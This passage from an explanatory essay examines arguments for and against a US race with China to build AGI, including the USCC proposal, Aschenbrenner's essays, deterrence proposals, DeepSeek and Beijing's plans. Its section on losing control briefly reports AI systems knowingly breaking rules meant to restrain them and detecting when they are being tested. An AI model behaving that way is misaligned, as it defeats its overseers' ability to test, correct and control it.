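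That recommendation was first in a list of 32, according to MeriTalk, which covers government technology. The full text is in USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the annual report. The commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It suggested that Congress pay for broad, multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the defence secretary give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority in the rules for defence purchases. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before all others, so a company making chips or electrical transformers would have had to fill the AGI project's orders first.

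The commission did not propose a budget, a deadline, a director or a laboratory. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who put the idea forward, told Axios (2025) that "we sort of left that to the executive branch". He pointed out that the Manhattan Project had also worked through contracts with industry. Companies such as DuPont did build and run the project's factories, but the government owned them and was the only customer for their output, whereas the AI companies would presumably have kept selling to the public.

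The commission also defined its goal in two incompatible ways. It described AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains, and added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only equalled humans in every domain would meet the first standard but not the second, so officials could not have used this definition to decide when to stop the programme.

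The companies that would have received the contracts had the most to gain from the proposal. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data software to the armed forces and intelligence agencies. That tie is a reason to look closely at the evidence behind the proposal, though it does not show that Palantir had any part in it.

### The evidence about China

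The commission's chapter on technology described China as working hard to catch up in AI but still mostly behind. It cited an estimate that Chinese companies were about five years behind the leaders in mass-producing the most advanced processors. The commission thought China was unlikely to catch up at scale in high-end AI chips with the technology of the time. The United States also had more computing power and better models. Alibaba's chairman said in April 2024 that Chinese firms were at least two years behind, although by June some analysts thought two Chinese models matched GPT-4 on certain measures.

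The military evidence was older. In a sample of almost 2,000 contracts that the Chinese armed forces awarded in 2020, researchers had found 119 directly related to AI. More than half of those were for autonomous vehicles or for surveillance and reconnaissance.

This evidence was useful on chips, weapons and commercial competition, but it did not show that the Chinese government was trying to build AGI first. The journalist Garrison Lovely made this objection the day the report came out, in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. He found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the report's 793 pages, all in the sections that recommended racing to build it. Helberg nevertheless told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", and did not respond to Lovely's request for comment.

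Lovely also found several technical mistakes, including references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. He was reminded of the missile gap, and noted that OpenAI's chief lobbyist had warned a Washington think tank of a "compute gap" the week before. According to the commission itself, any such gap favoured America.

Kuiken justified the proposal differently. He had told his fellow commissioners to assume that "at any time we are going to be surprised" by how advanced China was, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to find out. General Groves had reasoned similarly about Germany in 1944. Kuiken had a point, because American intelligence had misjudged the Soviet bomb, and the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised Washington two months after his commission reported. But even if a country's models are surprisingly good, that is little evidence of what its government wants.

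Two years after the proposal, Congress had not created the programme. In February 2025 the commissioners were still presenting their report to lawmakers, who were busy with the budget. By then the largest technology companies were spending enormous sums of their own on AI, so there was less need for government funding. The commission has since moved on to other subjects, and USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) covers the AI "tech stack" alongside undersea competition and commodities markets. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) identifies AI, chips and data security as the main concerns of the report's 30 recommendations.

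### Aschenbrenner's case for racing

The best-known argument that the United States should race to build AGI is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays published in June 2024, five months before the commission's report. The essays reportedly found readers in Washington policy circles. Aschenbrenner had worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the company fired him that April, and he later started an investment fund based on the outlook in the essays.

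Aschenbrenner began with the trend in AI models. In his view, more computing power and better methods had taken OpenAI's models from roughly the level of a preschool child in 2019 to that of a bright secondary school pupil in 2023. He expected another jump of the same size by about 2027 to produce systems able to do an AI researcher's work. A company could then run millions of copies of such a system, day and night, and fit a decade of progress into a year or less.

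A one-year lead could then become a ten-year lead. Aschenbrenner compared the military effect to the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with far better technology destroyed Iraq's army and lost very few of its own soldiers.

He also thought a lead would make AI development safer, which answers the objection that racing is reckless. "A healthy lead gives us room to maneuver," he wrote, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. A country two years ahead could spend several months on alignment and still finish first, but a country only two months ahead would risk losing its lead. On this view, a close race is the most dangerous situation, and a country can avoid one by getting far ahead early and stopping its rival from stealing the results. Aschenbrenner thought AI companies' security was so poor that they were giving their lead away.

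Aschenbrenner's last argument was that if China won, its regime might never fall. Dictators have always depended on soldiers, police and officials who might refuse an order, but a ruler with superintelligent machines would no longer need them and could watch everyone else all the time. An American victory would have its own dangers, but he thought a democracy with checks on its leaders was much more likely to share the benefits and give up some of its power. He doubted that a treaty could prevent the race, because either side could break it and build superintelligence within months.

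*Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, adds two more arguments for racing before criticizing it. The first is that researchers may need very capable systems, both to study and as assistants, to learn how to align them, in which case slowing AI down would also slow safety research. The second is that if AGI would cure diseases and make people richer, every year of delay postpones those benefits.

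The idea of AI doing AI research, which sounded like the most speculative part of Aschenbrenner's case in 2024, now has the most evidence behind it. METR, which tests AI systems, estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time a skilled person needs, for a model to complete it half the time. This length rose from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours by November 2026, when METR reported that it was doubling every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, accept that the early stages of an intelligence explosion may already be visible in AI engineering.

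These figures show that AI can speed up AI development, but not that the leading country is pulling further ahead, since any laboratory with a good enough model can use it the same way.

### Whether there is a finish line

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan contrast AGI with the atomic bomb in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). The bomb test was a milestone because it plainly succeeded and because the bomb changed, within weeks, what the United States could do. Kapoor and Narayanan expect neither to be true of AGI. They think people will disagree about whether a given system qualifies, and that even one that does will change little on the day it appears. Companies, hospitals and armies will first have to work out what to use it for, test it, reorganise around it and decide how much to trust it, which Kapoor and Narayanan expect to take decades. They also distinguish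 capability from power, since a system that may be able to run a company has no power to do so until somebody puts it in charge.

The announcements of AGI in September 2026 fit this account well, since neither Washington nor Beijing behaved as though the contest had ended.

The argument is weaker against Aschenbrenner, because he was not relying on the rest of the economy to adopt AI. An AI company can put an automated researcher to work in its own data centre the day it is ready, and an air force needs far less time to adopt a new weapon than a whole economy does. Kapoor and Narayanan have since taken the prospect of automated AI research seriously, in a November 2026 essay with Rishi Bommasani, but they don't assume it will lead to superintelligence.

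People who believe in the race can also define its finish line as something other than AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the real goal is a decisive strategic advantage, and that AGI matters only as a way to get it. Such an advantage would give the race a definite end, which competition over economic growth lacks. They point out that nobody speaks of a GDP race, because there is no level of GDP at which one country has won for good.

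But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any particular system would give a country the power to dominate its rivals. If AI capability rose through numbered levels, a country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The advantage would depend on the size of the gap, and a rival could prevent it by keeping up. They also cite research on earlier general-purpose technologies which suggests that military strength will depend mainly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, which factories have to build however good the software is.

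In a comment that Obsolete reprinted, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asked what the United States would do if it reached AGI a year before China and China responded with a crash programme of its own. The Americans could sabotage Chinese computers on a huge scale, bomb data centres, sell China the technology, or enjoy a year of rapid growth and then watch China catch up. Advocates who reject the violent options need to explain how else the lead would become permanent. Aschenbrenner proposed using the lead to negotiate from strength and offering other countries a share of the benefits, but this would work only if China believed the threat behind the offer.

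### Knowledge leakage and lasting leads

The gap may also close by itself. Arbel and Tokson argue that knowledge about AI spreads so quickly that a country that speeds up its own progress also speeds up its rivals' progress. Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built some of its models on Llama, which Meta had released for anyone to download, and Meta then reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had done so well.

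Some of the leaks are involuntary. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies distilled its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

Sometimes learning that a technology is possible is enough for rivals to pursue it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that worked through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed little about the method, but other laboratories could see that it worked, and DeepSeek released a similar model four months later. Stalin had likewise learned from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb was worth building.

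The USCC's own chapter supports this argument. The commission reported that Chinese companies had relied almost entirely on American models that were free to download, but did not consider what this meant for a crash programme. If American advances reach China within months, the programme would have sped up China's progress towards AGI as well as America's.

Arbel and Tokson think first-mover advantages are weak in commerce too. A senior Google engineer warned in an internal memo that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", meaning anything to stop customers from leaving. Many users choose a model because it is cheap, fast or reliable, and Chinese laboratories have had to become good at making models cheap to run. In 2024 China added generating capacity equal to about a third of the entire American grid, several times what the United States built that year. Arbel and Tokson overstate this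 advantage in electricity when they write that China added more than the American grid's entire capacity.

One serious reply is that leakage takes time, and rivals might not have enough time to catch up during an intelligence explosion. A four-month delay mattered little when models improved slowly. If AI were fitting a decade of research into a year, four months would bring more than three years of progress at the earlier pace. A company could also keep its best models to itself during that period, so rivals would have no access to them and couldn't distil them.

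Arbel and Tokson, who doubt that progress would be exponential, answer that the rival would start to catch up as soon as its own systems began to improve themselves. Espionage might close the gap even sooner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention a security scale on which a developer at level five can keep out a determined major state. They put AI companies at level two or three and think reaching level five would take much longer than a few months. A state that stole a model halfway through an intelligence explosion would wipe out most of the lead if it had enough chips to run the model.

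The other reply starts from that last condition. Arbel and Tokson admit that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography. Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. They are hard to copy because much of the knowledge is held by engineers and suppliers and can't be downloaded. In 2024 the USCC reported that China made only about 1% of its lithography tools itself and had imported $42.5 billion worth of chipmaking equipment in 2023.

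A country could keep a lasting lead through hardware even if its ideas leak. Once AI does the research, a country with ten times the computing power of a rival and the same software can run ten times as many automated scientists. Arbel and Tokson largely accept that hardware matters. They say that a lasting American lead would depend on chip design, lithography, data centres and power stations, and that the government can support all of these without giving up ordinary safety regulation.

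This is a good answer to lobbyists who use the race to argue against regulation, but a weaker one to the USCC, which had mostly asked for money and priority for the same industries. It also leaves open whether a large advantage in chips, combined with self-improving AI, could become decisive, and neither side has the evidence to settle that.

### How a race could defeat itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, accepts the main premises of the case for racing but argues against it. The paper assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. A state that saw its rival about to win would then have a strong reason to attack while it still could. Both sides would also have reason to neglect safety, making them more likely to lose control of what they build. If one government did succeed, its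 own courts, legislature and voters might be unable to check its power. All three dangers grow with the size of the expected advantage, so the premise used to justify a race also implies that racing is more dangerous.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back if it were confident that the other would too. They think this makes an agreement achievable. That may be optimistic, since each side would have to check what the other was doing in its data centres, but a trust dilemma offers more hope of agreement than a prisoner's dilemma.

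*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is mainly concerned with the danger of attack. Its lead author is Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. His two co-authors are more surprising, because Eric Schmidt had chaired the commission that warned Congress about China in 2021, and Alexandr Wang had advertised an "AI War" in the newspapers less than two months before the paper appeared. They argue that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would provoke the countries it was meant to beat. The project could not stay secret, because satellites would see the huge, power-hungry data centres it needed. They expect that China, fearing that it would be dominated or that an American system would escape control and kill its people, would respond with spying and covert sabotage. If those failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks and finally to missile strikes on the data centres.

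"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that each power can already sabotage its rivals' AI projects. It calls the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and urges governments to make the threat explicit so that no country tries to build superintelligence alone. It accepts competition in general, and recommends that the United States build more of its own chips and drones. Wang, a co-author, went to run Meta's new superintelligence laboratory a few months later.

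Nuclear deterrence is an uncertain guide here. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a government might wrongly suspect its rival of training a forbidden model in a particular building, and bomb it. Deterrence also fails if either government does not believe in superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the idea deserves study, but add that it would probably only delay dangerous systems. Better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers build such systems without giant data centres that a rival could attack.

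Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether states would attack at all. Policymakers with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and a government seems unlikely to risk nuclear war over research that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and an intelligence explosion visibly under way would be much harder to ignore. A race would also raise the stakes over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. War could therefore start without either government planning an attack, in a crisis where both are frightened and neither can tell who is ahead.

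The argument about losing control has more direct evidence. Rendall and colleagues cite incidents from the summer of 2026 in which AI systems knowingly broke rules meant to restrain them, and note that the leading models can often detect when they are being tested. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain why speed makes this worse. If a race doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it, so they will know less about safety at every level of capability, even if safety research depends on having capable models. Much of that research also consists of testing models for danger, which is of little use if the race keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails.

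A lead could give a country time for safety work, as Aschenbrenner claims, but only if the country chooses to use it that way. Rendall and colleagues observe that the Trump administration has announced its intention to dominate AI and shown little concern about alignment. A government that had spent years telling the public that winning was all that mattered would find it hard to pause for six months near the end of the race. They also ask how Washington would impose its safety rules on China without a war. They suggest sharing safety research, since no country gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. The United States did something similar in the Cold War, when it told the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

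*Against racing to AGI* is the most systematic of these critiques and tries to express the argument in payoffs. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which a player gets 4 points for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. The paper then lowers the payoff for racing together to 1 because of the added risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because a decisive advantage is uncertain. It concludes that racing is no longer the dominant choice.

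The revised numbers do not quite support the authors' case. A state whose rival holds back now gets 3 points whether it races or not, but a state whose rival races gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore never worse and sometimes better. The authors warn readers not to rely on the exact figures, and their case rests instead on the claim that racing makes a state's rival more likely to race too. They say they are unsure what a state should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless. Many American advocates of racing believe the United States is in that situation.

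### An illustration with numbers

Much of this disagreement is about how bad it would be if the other side won. A simple model shows why this matters so much. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates of the real risks.

Suppose that winning is worth 1 to each country, a victory by the rival is worth *v*, and losing control of AI is worth 0 to everyone. Let *r* be the chance that humans lose control, and *w* a country's chance of winning if they don't. The country's expected payoff is then

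(1 − *r*) × (*w* + (1 − *w*) × *v*).

If both countries race, the risk of losing control is 20%, and each has an even chance of winning. If both hold back, the risk falls to 5% and the chances stay even. If only one races, the risk is 15%, and the racer wins 80% of the time.

Someone who thinks a rival's victory would be terrible might set *v* at 0.2, while someone who expects life to go on much as before, with a richer and more influential rival, might set it at 0.8.

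| What the country and its rival do | Payoff if *v* = 0.2 | Payoff if *v* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Both hold back | 0.57 | 0.855 |
| The country races alone | 0.714 | 0.816 |
| The country holds back alone | 0.306 | 0.714 |

When *v* is 0.2, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 0.714 instead of 0.57 if the rival holds back, and 0.48 instead of 0.306 if the rival races. In this prisoner's dilemma, both countries therefore race and get 0.48 each, although each would get 0.57 if both held back.

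When *v* is 0.8, each country does best to copy the other. If its rival holds back, holding back is better than racing, by 0.855 to 0.816. If its rival races, racing is better, but only by 0.72 to 0.714. This is Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. With these numbers, a country should race only if it is at least 87% sure that its rival will, because racing against a rival that holds back is a bigger mistake than holding back against one that races.

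The change comes when *v* passes about 0.67, and above about 0.82 a country does best to hold back whatever its rival does. But even with *v* at 0.2, a country facing a restrained rival should hold back if it thinks racing alone carries more than a 32% risk of losing control.

Nobody can measure *v* or *r*, so governments depend on what people tell them. When Vice President Vance warned that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (quoted by Arbel and Tokson), he was in effect arguing that *v* is very low. When Helberg said that China was already racing, he was making a claim about the rival's choice. That claim would not affect the decision if *v* were 0.2, because the United States should race anyway, but it could be decisive if *v* were 0.8. Racing may be the rational response if these claims are true, but false claims can make it look rational even to people who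 reason well.

China makes the same calculation, and its *v* depends on what it expects from an American victory. Suppose American officials set their *v* at 0.8, but their promises of global dominance lead Chinese officials to set theirs at 0.2. China will then race whatever the United States does. Once American officials are sure of that, their best choice is to race too, and the United States ends up with 0.72 instead of the 0.855 it could have had if both countries had held back.

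## DeepSeek and whether China is racing to AGI

Two months after the USCC urged Congress to race China to AGI, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that roughly matched the best reasoning model OpenAI was selling. American politicians took it as proof that a race was under way and that the United States could lose. DeepSeek's founder did hope to build AGI, but that doesn't show that the Chinese government was trying to get there first. The government's published plans are mostly about getting people to use AI.

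### The DeepSeek shock

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund whose co-founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for DeepSeek's research. On 26 December 2024, DeepSeek published V3, a general language model, with a technical report on its training. The final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a less capable version of the H100 that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which put the cost of the run at $5.576 million.

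DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. It had trained V3 further to reason at length before answering, and R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests of mathematics and programming. Anyone could download R1 for free. DeepSeek's paid service charged $2.19 per million tokens (fragments of words) of R1's output, while OpenAI charged $60 for the same amount from o1. Over the following weekend, DeepSeek's app climbed towards the top of Apple's American download chart, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment".

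On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss by any company until then. Brown recalls in *China's DeepSeek illustrates how AI is shaping our political norms* that President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call". Within days Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, used the same phrase in the Senate.

DeepSeek's release resembled Sputnik in how much it surprised Americans, but in few other ways. The Soviet Union had reached orbit first, through a secret state programme that also built missiles, whereas DeepSeek was a private company that followed OpenAI by four months and then published its model and an account of its method.

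David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to rescind President Biden's executive order on AI, Transformer reports. Trump had promised during his campaign to rescind the order and did so on the day R1 came out, so R1 gave Sacks a good argument for a decision Trump had already made.

### What the $5.6 million covered

Many commentators compared DeepSeek's $5.6 million with the billions that American AI companies were spending, a comparison DeepSeek had not made. The $5.6 million was for training V3, not R1. DeepSeek stated in its report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and it also excluded salaries and the purchase of the chips. In September 2025 DeepSeek said that training R1 from V3 had cost another $294,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the company and its parent had spent more than $500 million on chips over the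 years.

The fair comparison is with the final training run of a similar American model. In an essay that January, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which his company had trained about a year earlier, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He thought V3 came close to American models that were seven to ten months older, and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was already falling about fourfold a year. On those figures, DeepSeek had done very good work and its model was several times cheaper, but not hundreds of times cheaper. Amodei was a competitor defending the chip controls, so he had reason to play down the achievement, but unlike most commentators, he knew what such models cost to train.

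The cost figure had been public for a month when the shares fell, so investors were probably reacting more to R1's performance, the app's sudden popularity and one another than to news about training costs.

### Fewer chips or more

Investors who sold Nvidia's shares reasoned that if a good model needed far fewer chips, AI companies would buy fewer. Asia Times reported predictions that DeepSeek would start a "slow unwinding of the AI bet" in the West.

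Others expected cheap models to increase demand for chips. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, cited William Stanley Jevons, an English economist who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because they made steam power worth using in many more places. The effect depends on how much more people use AI when the price falls. If each task needs a tenth as many chips, the total number of chips needed halves if people use AI five times as much and doubles if they use it twenty times as much.

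Nvidia's sales rose from $39.3 billion in the quarter that ended just before its shares fell to $57 billion in the quarter to October 2025 and $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026. The shares dropped again in April 2025, when Trump announced sweeping tariffs, and did not regain their price from before the DeepSeek fall until June. In July Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion, and in October the first worth $5 trillion.

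Investors who sold in January because they expected chip sales to shrink were wrong. That does not prove Jevons right about AI, since the largest American companies had already planned huge data-centre budgets for 2025, and they used efficient methods to build better models as well as to serve more customers. Fear of falling behind may also have raised demand, if R1 convinced American executives that a rival was close and so gave them another reason to buy chips, even though it had shown how to manage with fewer.

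### One chip, four readings

In *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) studied how people talked about DeepSeek in the months after R1's release. They compared official American texts, articles from the Chinese state news site Xinhuanet, and public discussions on Reddit in the United States and Zhihu in China.

All four sets of texts discussed the Nvidia chips behind R1. American officials saw restricting chips as a way to limit China, but thought the restrictions were being evaded. A House committee accused Nvidia of designing chips to get around the export controls and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. Xinhuanet's writers argued that the American blockade was meant to strangle Chinese industry but had only made it more inventive. Engineers on Zhihu cheered DeepSeek but pointed out that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for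 programming its chips. Reddit users linked the chips to Nvidia's share price.

Liu and Widder use American export controls on chips to illustrate a loop they call "discursive-material articulation". Claims that there is an AI race help justify spending, restrictions and new institutions, and people then cite these as proof of the race and ask for more. The controls led Nvidia to make a weaker chip for China, DeepSeek did well with it, and American officials treated the result as grounds for tighter controls.

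Before R1, investors and officials had based their plans on the belief that better AI needs ever more computing power. R1 could have weakened that belief. According to Liu and Widder, neither the American nor the Chinese government gave it up, and American officials argued that efficient Chinese models made it more urgent to build data centres and power supplies.

The comparison is good evidence that the same facts could be used to support different policies, since people cited one chip in arguing for both tighter American controls and Chinese self-reliance. It is weaker evidence about causes, since texts can show that officials cited the race when they asked for money, but not that they would have failed to get it otherwise. The two official sources also aren't equivalent, because a congressional committee can attack the administration and Nvidia, whereas Xinhua is a government agency. Zhihu's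 users write under censorship, and the people who discuss chips there or on Reddit are hardly typical of either country.

The loop explanation also leaves out the possibility that the participants were partly right. Companies that spent more on computing power did get more capable models over the next two years, and they could cite those models, as well as the data centres, as evidence.

### What Beijing has planned

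The Chinese government's most detailed statement of its aims is *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called AI Plus. The State Council, China's cabinet, published it seven months after the DeepSeek shock. It sets out plans to use AI throughout science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and international cooperation, with examples such as crop breeding, virtual teachers and care for the elderly. Its main targets are for adoption of smart devices and AI agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These targets are loose, since the devices include phones and cars as well as robots.

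AI Plus also has a section on the technology itself, in which the State Council supports more efficient training methods, open-source software, breakthroughs in very large computing clusters and research along several paths. Transformer points out that it does not mention AGI or superintelligence. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, technologies that benefit countries when widely used.

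AGI appears in the five-year plan that the Chinese legislature adopted in March 2026. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls it the first consequential national policy document to mention the term. The mention comes at the end of a sentence about other kinds of AI, where the planners promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". A forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, notes that this is less than half a sentence in 140 pages and suggests that the planners did not understand what they were writing about. They may instead have not yet decided what to do about AGI. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, had already told officials to pay attention to AGI in April 2023.

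Translation adds to the uncertainty because the Chinese term for AGI can mean "general-purpose AI", which sounds more like a versatile tool than a machine that equals humans. But Chinese laboratories also use the term in OpenAI's sense, so it doesn't by itself show what the planners intend.

The plan gives far more space to AI in general. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan. But Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) finds the government's tone "remarkably subdued", considering how well Chinese models were doing. Both can be true, because the planners mention AI often but promise little that is spectacular.

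Chorzempa also warns against treating the two countries as opposites. Chinese planners want to accelerate AI and "win the strategic initiative" in fierce international competition, and their American counterparts write in much the same way. Beijing clearly believes it is competing, but the contest it describes is mainly over industry, chips and adoption.

### Chinese companies that do want AGI

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business publication 36Kr in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI. He thought AGI might take two, five or ten years, but would arrive within his lifetime. He also wanted Chinese companies to stop following American ones and make original discoveries.

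Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing company, is a much larger company with the same stated goal. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that pursuing AGI was its first priority in AI. That September he said AGI was certain to arrive and would be only a step towards superintelligence. Zhipu was founded by researchers at Tsinghua University, and its head, Zhang Peng, has also made AGI the company's aim. He has been more cautious than Wu about superintelligence, and suggested in autumn 2025 that AI might surpass people in some respects by 2030 but remain far behind in others.

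These companies have much less money than their American rivals. Transformer puts Zhipu's total funding, including its stock market listing, at around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, which has raised far more from other investors. Kyle Chan of Brookings says Chinese developers are racing instead on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines, partly because of government policy and partly because they have fewer resources.

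His second reason matters because a company that spends little may want to spend more but be unable to. Liang had complained in 2024 that he was short of chips, and a company that would train much larger models if it had the chips is still trying to reach the frontier.

Chinese researchers also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that building larger language models will lead there. That method is the reason American officials watch the number of chips. Zhu and the computer scientist Andrew Yao believe that a system must act in the physical world to become general.

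### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about race narratives in 2018 and returned to them in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. The paper is about the strongest version of the narrative, in which China is racing the United States to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this narrative is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

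His reasoning starts from the definition of a race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) states that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. If the Chinese state is mainly trying to spread AI through its economy, it is not in the race that Americans describe. According to the same paper, the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the fiction dangerous because it could push China into the race it describes. There is some anecdotal evidence of this in China. Samm Sacks of New America was at a meeting in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. One Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about global dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translated a widely read blog post by Liu Shengyu,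 a DeepSeek researcher who expected AI to overtake him at his own speciality within a year. Liu kept working on AI because he thought other companies would build the same systems anyway, and wrote that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and thought everyone should have it cheaply and openly. He was describing competition between companies, but distrust of an American company was one of his reasons for taking part.

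The argument is strong for the Chinese government, whose published plans do not resemble a rush to build superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* likewise concluded in 2025 that no such race was yet under way, despite the rhetoric. The argument is weaker for Chinese companies, since Liang and Wu chose AGI as a goal and said so in public, and their companies can compete with OpenAI without orders from the Politburo.

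Chinese state media also used the language of racing. Liu and Widder report that Xinhua celebrated R1 as a model that had come out of nowhere, put China in front and left the United States to follow. Xinhua was boasting about one model, not setting out a plan for lasting dominance, but an American reader could reasonably have concluded that the Chinese state cared about being ahead.

### The evidence on the other side

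Chinese authorities treat AI researchers as a national asset. In early 2025 they told leading AI entrepreneurs and scientists to avoid travelling to the United States, and journalists reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Officials reportedly feared that travellers might give away secrets or that the United States might detain them to gain leverage. These measures are consistent with a secret AGI project, but also with an ordinary wish to protect a valuable industry, and several of the companies concerned were publishing their models for anyone to use.

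The state also puts a great deal of money behind AI. In January 2025, the state-controlled Bank of China announced that it would provide 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years, an average of $28 billion a year across the whole industry. In 2026, the technology analyst Paul Triolo reported for DigiChina that some big banks aimed to increase lending to innovative companies by around 30%. The heaviest state support goes to chipmaking, according to MERICS's *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*. Chip factories would be essential to a Chinese AGI programme, but China would want them anyway after years of American export controls.

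Talk of superintelligence has become more common in China since Wu's speech in September 2025, and Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that some Americans were taking notice. Wu also had a commercial interest in such talk, because more ambitious AI needs more of the cloud computing that Alibaba sells. In the same speech, he announced that Alibaba would spend more on cloud computing than the $53 billion it had already planned. American officials should be as careful with Wu's claims about AGI as investors should be with Jensen Huang's.

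Janes, a defence intelligence publisher, reports that China's 2026 five-year plan gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, with more AI and more unmanned and autonomous systems. This is good evidence of an arms race, but not much evidence that China is racing to AGI, because narrow systems for guiding drones or finding targets would be enough to meet most of these military goals.

The quality of Chinese models is the hardest fact for sceptics to explain. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) reports that American models with downloadable weights lag behind Chinese ones in coding, agentic tasks and general intelligence tests. In early December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked first among such models on an independent index. The best American models, whose weights are private, were still some months ahead, but oiip finds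 that open models have consistently closed such gaps within months. Choyleva (2026), in *China is betting on spreading AI*, argues that China can pursue frontier AI and wide deployment together. If so, it is too simple to say that America chases AGI while China deploys AI. Chinese companies are close enough to the frontier that their government could start a serious race at short notice.

However, giving away model weights is odd for anyone seeking a decisive strategic advantage, because American companies can download them too. It makes sense for a company that is slightly behind and wants developers to adopt its products, though such a company might stop once it was ahead. Chorzempa noted that the five-year plan leaves companies free to keep their models private, and in November 2026 Alibaba did not release the weights of its new flagship, Qwen4-Max. If only one company withholds its weights,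 it is probably protecting its revenue.

The public evidence suggests that China's leading AI companies are competing with American ones at the frontier, that several of them aim to build AGI, and that the state helps them with money, chips and electricity. But no public evidence shows that the government has decided to prioritize reaching AGI first over almost everything else, which is what the USCC proposed that the United States do.

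### What a crash programme would look like

The Chinese government might decide to race to AGI without publishing anything about it. But a crash programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project would be hard to hide, so outsiders can look for changes in how China uses its chips, electricity and people.

Centralised computing power would be the clearest sign that China is racing to AGI. Chinese companies hold their chips separately, and the best companies would need far more chips in one place to train a model much larger than any American one. The government could take chips from Alibaba, Tencent and others and assign them to one laboratory, but Transformer reports no concerted move to do this.

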